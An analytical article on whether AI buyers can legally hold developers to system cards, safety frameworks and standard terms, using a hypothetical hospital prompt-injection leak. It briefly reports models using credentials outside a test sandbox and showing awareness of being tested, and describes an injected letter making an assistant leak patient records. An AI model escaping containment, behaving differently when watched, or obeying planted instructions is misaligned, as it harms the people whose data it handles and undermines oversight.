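# Safety Frameworks and System Cards as Procurement Evidence: Can Buyers Hold AI Developers to Published Commitments?

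## Safety documents, AI buyers and the legal force of a statement

Companies and public bodies that buy artificial intelligence increasingly ask for the developer's safety documents before they sign. The best known is the system card, a published report on a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Suppose a hospital group wants an AI assistant to read referral letters and draft replies. Its security staff worry about prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a document the model will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had a success rate of 99.79% against such attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23%. Reassured, the hospital signs. Some months later, a doctored letter gets through and the assistant sends patient records to a stranger. The hospital wants to know what it can claim from OpenAI based on that figure.

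A buyer probably has very little legal recourse over a figure in a safety framework or system card unless its contract turned the figure into a promise. This is partly because of what these documents contain and partly because of ordinary contract law, which makes few allowances for AI.

### What the documents contain

System cards descend from two 2018 proposals. In one of them, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany each trained model, listing its intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and test results for separate groups of people, such as those of different ages or skin types. They expected organisations to consult the cards when deciding whether to adopt a technology. They also thought that people affected by a model might use its card to pursue remedies, so the idea of using a card as evidence in a dispute dates from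 the original proposal.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) based its proposal on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that its product meets a specified standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests. Because a supplier that can choose its own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, the paper called for the AI industry to codify both. Today's system cards also rely on the developer's own tests, but mostly without a specified standard.

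These documents have also grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics from biological weapons to the model's honesty under pressure. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and used outside testers for some. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested whichever version suited the question and noted which one it used each time, so a buyer of Fable has to check whether a figure is for Fable or Mythos.

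A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is typical. It defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model without extra protection could add to the risk of severe harm, for instance by giving substantial help with a major cyberattack. Google tests models for signs that they are nearing a level. If a model reaches one, Google prepares a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and releases the model to the public only after an internal body has accepted that argument. The framework is not designed to prevent ordinary data security failures, such as a leak of records at one hospital.

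Frameworks differ between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares those of twelve developers. Nine have capability thresholds, eight have conditions for halting a release, and all twelve have provisions for updating the framework. A developer may also have more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework, written around its legal duties in California and the European Union, in addition to its main policy, the Preparedness Framework. A contract that refers to "the developer's safety framework" could mean either.

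The acceptable use policy differs from the other documents because it sets out the developer's rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a hospital that uses Claude to recommend a treatment to have a qualified person review the recommendation before it reaches the patient, and to tell the patient that AI helped produce it. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may suspend or end the customer's access. Buyers sometimes collect this policy with the other documents as proof that a vendor is responsible, but it is largely a list of the buyers' own obligations.

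### Four kinds of statement

A system card contains statements of very different legal weight, and it helps to sort them into measured results, descriptions of current safeguards, judgements, and intentions.

Measured results are the easiest statements to prove true or false, but they often help the buyer least. The 99.79% figure is the share of attacks that Astra resisted when OpenAI tested it with an automated attacker. The statement is false if OpenAI misreported that result, but a single failure by the hospital's assistant doesn't make it false. Even if the same rate held for attacks in the hospital's post, about 21 in every 10,000 would succeed, and OpenAI doesn't promise that the rate will hold there.

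Developers sometimes publish incorrect scores. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A hospital that read the card and signed a contract before the revision could point to about as clear a factual error as a buyer will find, but it would still have to show that the difference mattered.

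Test results are also becoming a less reliable guide to how models behave in real use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a report by Help Net Security (2026), describes a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A buyer may therefore learn less from the 3.1% figure, even if it is accurate, than they would have a year ago.

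Descriptions of safeguards are usually the best material in a card. OpenAI states that it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer and user intended) to all use of Astra with tools outside the company. The monitoring is either running or not, and the word "all" leaves little room for argument. But safeguards, and developers' descriptions of them, can change after a card is published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 appeared on 9 June, and by 11 June Anthropic had revised its account of one set of safeguards. In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust and may well be right, but a description that was true when the buyer signed the contract can become false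 without anyone having lied. The buyer therefore needs the developer to promise to keep the safeguard running, or at least to give notice before changing it.

Judgements are harder to verify. In its September card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. No instrument can measure whether such a risk is "low", and Google admits in its framework that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has reviewed many of these cards, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides on "vibes", mostly with good results. To prove such a judgement false, a buyer would have to show that the developer did not really hold it, or that it implied facts the developer knew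 to be untrue. Proving either would normally require internal documents that the buyer could get only through a lawsuit.

Of the statements a developer publishes, statements of intention have the least legal force unless they are written into a contract. Google writes that it will review its framework at least once a year, but also that it may change its approach over time. A company that sincerely announces a plan and later drops it has not misrepresented its intentions, so a buyer who relied on the announcement has no claim for misrepresentation unless it can show that the company never meant to follow through. If the parties put the same sentence in their contract, with "shall" and a date, it becomes an ordinary contractual promise to the buyer.

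### From statement to remedy

Under American law, the hospital has two main claims. It can claim misrepresentation, arguing that a false statement led it to sign, or breach of warranty, arguing that the seller promised the statement was true and must pay if it was not, even if no one was at fault.

Both claims begin with a representation, a statement of fact made to the buyer before or in the contract. A card on a public website is weak evidence of one, because OpenAI addressed it to the world at large. The hospital's position is stronger if it can show who read the card, when, and which version they read, and stronger still if a salesperson attached the card to a bid. In a misrepresentation claim, the hospital must also show reliance, meaning that the figure influenced its decision and that trusting it was reasonable. A buyer whose own engineers had tested the model and found it easy to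 fool would struggle to show this.

A warranty claim can require the buyer to prove less. Almost every US state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by making any "affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". A description of the goods counts too. The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one.

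Courts disagree about how much a buyer must have relied on a warranty for it to be part of the "basis of the bargain". In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), a dispute over the sale of some magazines, New York's highest court held that a buyer who had come to doubt a warranted fact before closing could still sue, because it had paid for the seller's promise. Two years later, in *Galli v. Metz*, a federal appeals court applying New York law limited that rule. If the seller itself disclosed the truth before closing, a buyer who goes ahead without reserving its rights gives up the claim. That limit could matter a great deal for system cards, which are full of disclosures. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the Astra card's discussion of its alignment tests to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A buyer who signs after that date will find it difficult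 to sue over the encouraging result while ignoring the caveat.

Section 2-313 may not cover AI models at all. It belongs to Article 2 of the Code, which applies to "transactions in goods", meaning movable things. Courts have extended the article to packaged software, as a federal appeals court did in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991). But a customer who uses Astra over the internet never receives a copy of it, and many courts regard hosted software as a service, which leaves the buyer with the general common law of contract. A developer can warrant a fact under the common law too, but it is harder for the buyer to argue that a statement outside the signed agreement became one of its terms.

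The parties can address that doubt through incorporation by reference, which means making an outside document part of the contract by naming it there. They should identify the card by title, version and date, since a link to a page that may change can lead to a dispute over which version they meant. Even then, the hospital may get less than it expects, because a contract that incorporates a table of test results arguably warrants only that the tests came out as reported. If the hospital wants the assistant to resist attacks at a stated rate in the hospital's own mail system, the contract must promise that explicitly.

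If it does, the hospital must still prove breach, meaning that the product it actually used fell short of what the developer promised. It must also prove loss. The Code's basic measure of loss is the difference between the value of the goods as promised and their value as delivered, which may be small for a software subscription. The larger costs come from notifying patients, answering regulators and settling claims. Lawyers class most of these costs as consequential damages, which the Code generally lets two businesses agree to exclude. Even if the hospital wins every earlier point, it may therefore get only a partial refund or the right to end the contract. How far developers exclude consequential damages depends on their standard terms.

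Sellers also have well-tried ways to block a claim before a court considers whether the system card was accurate. A disclaimer alone has limited effect. With words such as "as is", a seller can exclude implied warranties, which the law would otherwise add, such as fitness for ordinary use. It cannot so easily cancel an express warranty it has given, because under section 2-316 the disclaimer fails where the two cannot reasonably stand together. An entire-agreement clause is more effective. In it, both sides declare that the signed contract is complete and replaces whatever passed between them before. A court will then normally refuse to treat an earlier document, such as a system card, as a source of extra terms. A fraud claim often survives such a clause, but may not if the buyer also declared, specifically enough, that it had relied on no outside statements.

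Vague praise does not create an express warranty. Section 2-313 excludes statements that are merely the seller's opinion or commendation, which American lawyers call puffery. OpenAI introduces one part of its card with the claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a judge could fairly ask what "better" means. In the same paragraph, OpenAI reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A buyer should put this result in the contract rather than the general claim, because it is specific enough to be true or false.

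In England, a buyer induced to sign a contract by the other party's false statement of fact can claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, unless the other party proves that it reasonably believed the statement. A clause excluding that liability must be reasonable. Public authorities can also act under laws on deceptive practices and, where the US government is the customer, under the False Claims Act. These powers do not depend on the buyer having a warranty.

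### Who has a contract with whom

So far the hospital has bought directly from the developer. This is the simplest case, because the same company wrote the card and signed the contract. The hospital can at least ask for the card to become part of the contract, though the developer may refuse. Amelia Williams of the consultancy Trilateral Research writes in the Observer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for 88% of business use of language models, and argues that such vendors can set terms, and later change them, without negotiating.

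Many organisations buy through a cloud provider or another reseller rather than directly from the developer. Their contract is with the reseller, which vouches for the developer's system card only if it chooses to. The developer has promised these customers nothing. As a general rule, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, a requirement lawyers call privity. States differ on when a buyer further down the chain may enforce a manufacturer's express warranty, and businesses with purely financial losses tend to get the least help.

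The developer's rules, by contrast, still apply further down the supply chain. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. A hospital that buys through a reseller can therefore be subject to the developer's restrictions without holding any of its assurances. The hospital should ask the reseller to give the warranty in the reseller's own name, and leave the reseller to obtain a matching one from the developer.

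A firm that builds its own product on a model is both a buyer and a seller. If it copies the 99.79% figure into its brochure, it makes its own representation to customers, and it may have to answer for that figure without having any claim against OpenAI. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), warns that a company running a customer-facing chatbot on Claude may also be exposed to risk from its users' behaviour under Anthropic's policy, in force since 12 November 2026.

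The finished product also differs from what the developer tested. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from TAIRC, notes that a reseller may add moderation controls, an integrator may add document retrieval or ranking, and the customer brings its own prompts and access rules. Each can change how the system performs. Arnold and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, when they chose to document the whole service because safe components can still add up to an unsafe system. For a hospital that buys a letter-reading product from such a firm, the Astra card is evidence about one component. The firm that assembled the product can test all of it, and is also the firm the hospital can sue.

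## Anthropic's revised safety policy and the wording of other developers' promises

A buyer who relies on a developer's safety framework has to allow for the developer changing it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy dates from 2023 and was the first of its kind. Its best-known promise was to pause training if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped it. A customer who had chosen Anthropic because of the promise would probably have had no claim, since Anthropic had always kept the right to change the policy.

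### The old text and the new

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards ready. Anthropic called the next set AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

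Anthropic also said what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not provide immediately. It would first try interim measures of equal strength. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the weakness was in security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a model still in training matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". This is precise for a published promise because it specifies what triggers the pause and when it ends.

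A footnote near the end of the document weakened the commitment. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. If it did, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. At the highest threshold for AI research, version 2.2 required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Version 3.0 instead recommends that level of security to the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot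 commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes more detailed plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on other companies. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies if several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and a pause would hurt it most then.

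Two smaller changes matter to customers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to publish a new version before any change took effect, but under version 3.0 it may publish on the day the change takes effect, so customers might get no notice. Anthropic also now describes its safeguards in Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and promises to keep its practice in line with those descriptions or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore drop a safeguard and still keep this promise by reporting the change, although it adds that it should make a strong attempt not to raise the risk significantly.

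Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July. According to its public history of the policy, in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels may be impossible for any single company to implement. RAND,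 an American research organisation, describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

These points rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

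In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They disliked the revised policy at first but warmed to it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They would rather a company admitted its constraints than left in place a promise it wouldn't honour. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding, and they worry that other developers will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return.

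Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that it was still easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reports that Anthropic employees had on more than a dozen occasions described the policy as binding, and argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another writes that people made career decisions because of the promise. A defender of the change replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic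 for announcing the change openly, but thinks the company broke promises that people relied on.

Anthropic may well be right that stopping alone would do little for the world's safety, but that doesn't answer the critics' complaint about what the promise was worth. The critics' position is close to ordinary contract law. Courts will not enforce a promise that its maker can cancel at will, which they call illusory. A court would also ask a disappointed buyer the defender's question, and the buyer would need names, dates and documents to answer it.

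### A buyer who relied on the earlier text

Suppose the hospital had bought Claude in June 2025, and its security staff had read version 2.2 and recommended Anthropic partly because of the promise to pause. A misrepresentation claim would probably fail because that promise only stated an intention. The hospital might instead try promissory estoppel, under which American courts sometimes enforce a promise that was never part of a contract. It would have to show that Anthropic should have expected the hospital to act on the promise, that the hospital did so, and that only enforcement would avoid injustice. The hospital's reliance would also have to be reasonable, and the claim would probably fail on that requirement because version 2.2 included both the footnote about competitors and a procedure for changing the policy. Under that procedure, the chief executive and a designated officer propose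 a change and the board approves it.

Incorporating version 2.2 by title and date would leave the hospital better off, but the contract would then include the whole document, including the footnote and the amendment procedure. A second footnote lets Anthropic's chief executive or the designated officer decide what an ambiguous passage means. To avoid these terms, the hospital would have to copy the sentences it wanted into the contract and state that Anthropic could not change them without the hospital's consent. A contract that refers to the policy "as updated from time to time" gives the least protection. Under that wording, the February rewrite would have applied to the hospital automatically, limited at most by the duty of good faith that American law implies in contracts.

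Even with a perfect clause, the hospital would struggle to show a loss. If Anthropic trained its next model without the promised security, the assistant that reads the referral letters would work as before. The hospital might have lost more if Anthropic had kept its promise, since version 2.2 provided for withdrawing a model from use. A customer can sensibly ask for notice of any change to the policy and the right to end the contract without penalty if it dislikes the new version.

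### Promises that nobody can check

Buyers also have difficulty telling whether a developer has broken a promise. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in situations where it has not promised to delay. If Anthropic found a serious problem and carried on, a customer could not tell whether it had strongly considered a pause and decided against it or had given the question little thought, and neither would clearly break the promise.

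The second example is Anthropic's statement that it "will strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". To prove a breach, a buyer would have to show that Anthropic lowered a goal, that inability was the only reason, and that Anthropic had not tried to avoid lowering it. The claim would fail if Anthropic could cite any other reason, such as a changed view of the risk.

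More exact wording makes breaches easier to identify. Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months, and in October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Nobody was harmed, but the deadline was clear enough for Anthropic to recognize the breach and report it. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests, and concluded from its wider review that it needed more flexibility in its policies. That reaction is understandable, but it also shows why a developer that writes its own promises will tend to loosen them over time, since a vague promise rarely leads to an embarrassing disclosure.

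Other developers' frameworks are generally weaker. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored those of twelve companies for the research group SaferAI. They based their 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, their reasoning and supporting quotations. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic first at 34% and Cohere last at 8%. The study first appeared in December 2025, so Anthropic's score presumably applies to its older policy.

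The researchers concede that low scores may be natural when such a young field is judged by standards from industries with decades of practice. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A developer that matched the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion would score 51% overall, almost three times the median. It would score 54% on measures to reduce risk and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. Much of the shortfall in governance therefore comes from companies not promising what at least one competitor already promises.

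Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most important decisions, including whether to pause. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The researchers present the scores as a measure of what companies have written down, so a score doesn't show a buyer whether a company follows its framework or how careful it is in practice. Scoring also involves judgement, and the study mostly checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

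Two broader indexes have different limits. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators across six areas in that index, so it examines the wording of frameworks in less detail than their study does. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose about their data, models and customers' use of them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the researchers had changed many of the indicators in between. Because this index scores disclosure, a company can score well by disclosing that its model is unsafe. Buyers can use any of these scores to choose which vendors to question first, but none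 of the scores is a representation by the vendor, so a buyer misled by a high score has no claim against the vendor.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a promise that outsiders could check. In February 2025 it published a draft framework, which applied only to future models not yet in development, and undertook to produce a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed without any acknowledgement from xAI. The company published its framework in August. Nobody needed inside information to establish that it was late, but a customer who wanted a remedy would have had no measurable loss to claim for.

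Google's case depended on how it classified a release. In 2023 it agreed with the White House to publish reports on all "significant" new public models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published the card about three weeks later. Google said the release was "experimental" and that it publishes the card when a model becomes generally available. Customers could already use the model, so the promise was of little use to anyone who had to decide in those three weeks. A buyer can require the card before its staff first use a model, whatever the developer calls the release.

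### Statements to investors

Anthropic has also described its safety policy in its S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before selling shares to the public. It can be sued much more easily over this document, which it filed publicly on 26 October 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the planned sale at up to $64.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff reviewing such a filing may ask the company to substantiate its claims or say more about the risks. No American regulator reviews a system card in this way before publication.

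In an early November amendment to a filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November it amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But a customer who read only the card would have missed the more important news that the company had met the threshold.

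Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold very similar to the one in version 3.4, and reaching it would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Version 3.4 instead requires a list of security and monitoring projects and a Risk Report with outside review. It requires Anthropic to delay development only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds.

If a statement in the filing is false, investors have a strong claim. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares sold under a registration statement can sue if, when it took effect, it contained an untrue statement of material fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to show that they read the document or that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters, but not the company, can defend themselves by showing that they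 investigated properly. The claim is harder to prove where the statement is a judgement, as the finding on the threshold partly is, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an honest opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. The SEC can also bring its own case.

A customer normally can't use these securities laws. Section 11 lets people who acquired the shares recover compensation for a fall in their value. The general rule against securities fraud doesn't help either, because the Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps* (1975) that only people who bought or sold securities may bring a private claim under it. A hospital that owned Anthropic shares could sue under these laws over its investment, but not over its leaked patient records.

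The filing may still help a customer as evidence. If a developer has told investors one thing about its models and a buyer another, the buyer's lawyers can compare the two statements in a misrepresentation claim, and the filing may help to show what the developer knew and when. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, warns that the filing contains little about safety and mentions existential risk only briefly. Buyers will therefore find more about a particular model in its system card, but they should check the filing for statements about the company's direction that the card omits.

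## What standard commercial terms give a business buyer

Most business customers buy AI on the developer's standard terms, which largely determine how much of a system card the customer can enforce. OpenAI's terms include one warranty that might cover a system card, while Anthropic's and Google's have nothing similar. All three companies also cap their liability at about a year's fees, so a customer with a good claim over a serious data leak would usually recover only a small part of its loss.

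### The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The OpenAI wording compared here comes from the May 2025 edition of its Services Agreement. The current public edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The warranty, the disclaimer and the twelve-month cap are very likely still in it, because all three appear in an edition that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026.

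Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use Claude directly. Google sells its models to businesses mainly under its general cloud terms, which it last changed on 1 June 2026. Google Cloud's change log goes back to September 2022 and lists no changes to the warranty, disclaimer or entire-agreement clauses.

In the table, an indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues it.

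| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | May 2025 wording; current edition in force since 1 January 2026 | Current online version | Last changed 1 June 2026 |
| Warranty about the product | Services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation" | None | None |
| Disclaimer | "As is", subject to that warranty | "As is" and "as available" | All warranties outside the contract |
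| Entire agreement | Replaces earlier "agreements, communications and understandings" | Replaces "all other understandings or agreements" | Replaces earlier agreements; neither side relied on outside statements |
| Liability cap | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
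| Right to make changes | May update the service "periodically"; 30 days' notice of material changes to the terms | May update the terms 30 days after posting | May update the service and the terms |
| System cards and safety frameworks | Not named, but "Documentation" might include cards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the main terms |

Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. It also makes the customer responsible for checking whether the model's output suits the intended use.

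Customers get even less if they use a product before its full release. OpenAI offers beta services "as-is" and without indemnity under its *Service Terms*, and accepts no liability for them under its main agreement. For Gemini models used through its developer interface, Google Cloud limits its extra AI indemnity to "generally available versions".

### What has changed since 2023

During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, some argued that the law need not regulate the developers of general-purpose models, because firms building products on those models would demand safety guarantees before buying. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) tested this argument by comparing the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. It found that the terms gave firms building on the models no legally enforceable assurance about quality, reliability or accuracy.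 All five developers supplied their products "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages. Most also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid.

The study probably overstated how far its case applies to OpenAI's business customers. It examined the Terms of Use, but OpenAI had published its *Business terms* (2023) two months earlier, on 28 August. An early edition of those terms already contained the warranty about documentation.

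Anthropic has since improved its terms. In 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute, it made business customers cover it against essentially any claim related to their access to its models, even if they had broken none of its rules. Customers now have to cover it only against claims related to data they provide or to specified kinds of misuse. In an announcement reproduced by the blogger Nils Durner, Anthropic also promised that from January 2024 it would defend customers of its developer interface against copyright claims. These changes help a customer accused of copyright infringement, but not one whose assistant turns out to be less safe than the system card suggested.

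### A system card statement under OpenAI's terms

OpenAI writes in the Astra system card that it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra is used with tools outside the company. Suppose it switched this monitoring off for health customers for a month without changing the card, and in that month the doctored letter got through and the hospital's patient records leaked. The hospital had paid $20,000 a month for four months, and the leak cost it $2 million.

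The hospital would first have to show that the system card is part of the "Documentation", which OpenAI defines as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". A public system card fits that definition. If the meaning remains uncertain, California law, which governs OpenAI's contracts with American customers, lets a tribunal interpret the wording against OpenAI as the drafter. Anthropic avoids that rule with a clause under which neither side counts as the drafter.

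OpenAI would reply that software companies use "documentation" to mean technical guides, and that its agreement refers customers to the Documentation for usage limits. It could add that it listed the policies it wanted in the contract and left system cards out. A tribunal could side with either party. The hospital's argument is stronger for a sentence about how OpenAI runs the service than for a table of test scores. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes, so even if one customer wins on this point, others may never learn of it.

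If the card does count, the hospital is in a better position than with a misrepresentation claim. The warranty lasts for the whole contract, so it covers a safeguard that was running when the hospital signed and stopped later. But if OpenAI revised the card before switching off the monitoring, the service would still match its documentation. OpenAI must tell customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. However, OpenAI might not regard background monitoring as functionality.

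The hospital must also have followed the agreement, because the warranty applies only to permitted use. OpenAI forbids customers from processing protected health information unless they have signed its Healthcare Addendum. A hospital that processed this information without signing could lose both the warranty and its claim.

The hospital would also have to prove causation by showing that monitoring designed to catch misaligned behaviour would have stopped this attack, which it might not have. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for customer content and for "security failures" caused by it. OpenAI would cite that clause because the hospital gave the doctored letter to the assistant. The hospital would answer that the disclaimer cannot cancel the warranty.

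OpenAI excludes consequential damages, which probably make up most of the hospital's loss, but makes an exception for a breach of confidentiality. Patient records are confidential information under the agreement, so the hospital would argue that OpenAI disclosed them. OpenAI would say the hospital's own assistant sent them, using access the hospital had given it. Anthropic's terms have no exception for a breach of confidentiality.

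Even if the hospital won all these arguments, the cap would limit its recovery to the $80,000 it had paid, or 4% of its loss. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberately switching off a safeguard while continuing to advertise it might qualify, but the hospital would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

The hospital could also owe OpenAI money if patients sued OpenAI over the leak, because customers must cover claims related to their own applications and content. The cap does not limit that obligation, so the hospital could owe OpenAI far more than OpenAI could normally owe the hospital.

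A hospital that buys through a reseller might face the argument that OpenAI's liability is capped at zero, because OpenAI bases the cap on what the customer "paid to OpenAI" and the hospital paid only the reseller. Google Cloud avoids this by counting the fees paid to the reseller, but it won't pay damages that the customer has already claimed from the reseller for the same event.

### Claims for misrepresentation

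If instead the monitoring had never covered health customers, the statement would have been false when the hospital signed, and the hospital could claim misrepresentation without showing that the card was part of the contract. OpenAI's entire-agreement clause replaces earlier communications, but it does not have the customer declare that it relied on no outside statement.

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code also bars a company from using a contract to exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that the section prevents a company from capping damages for wilful injury, although a cap on damages for an ordinary breach of contract remains valid. The hospital could therefore seek its full loss if it could prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false.

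Proving that OpenAI was careless might be enough. In *Blankenheim v. E. F. Hutton* (1990), a California appeal court applied section 1668 to negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. But if OpenAI had reasonable grounds and was mistaken, the hospital would probably get no damages.

Google's customers have a harder time holding it to published commitments. Its cloud terms have long included a clause in which each side agrees that it did not rely on statements outside the contract and has no remedy for them, even if the other side made them negligently. The clause does not mention deliberate fraud, so a fraud claim is the most likely to survive.

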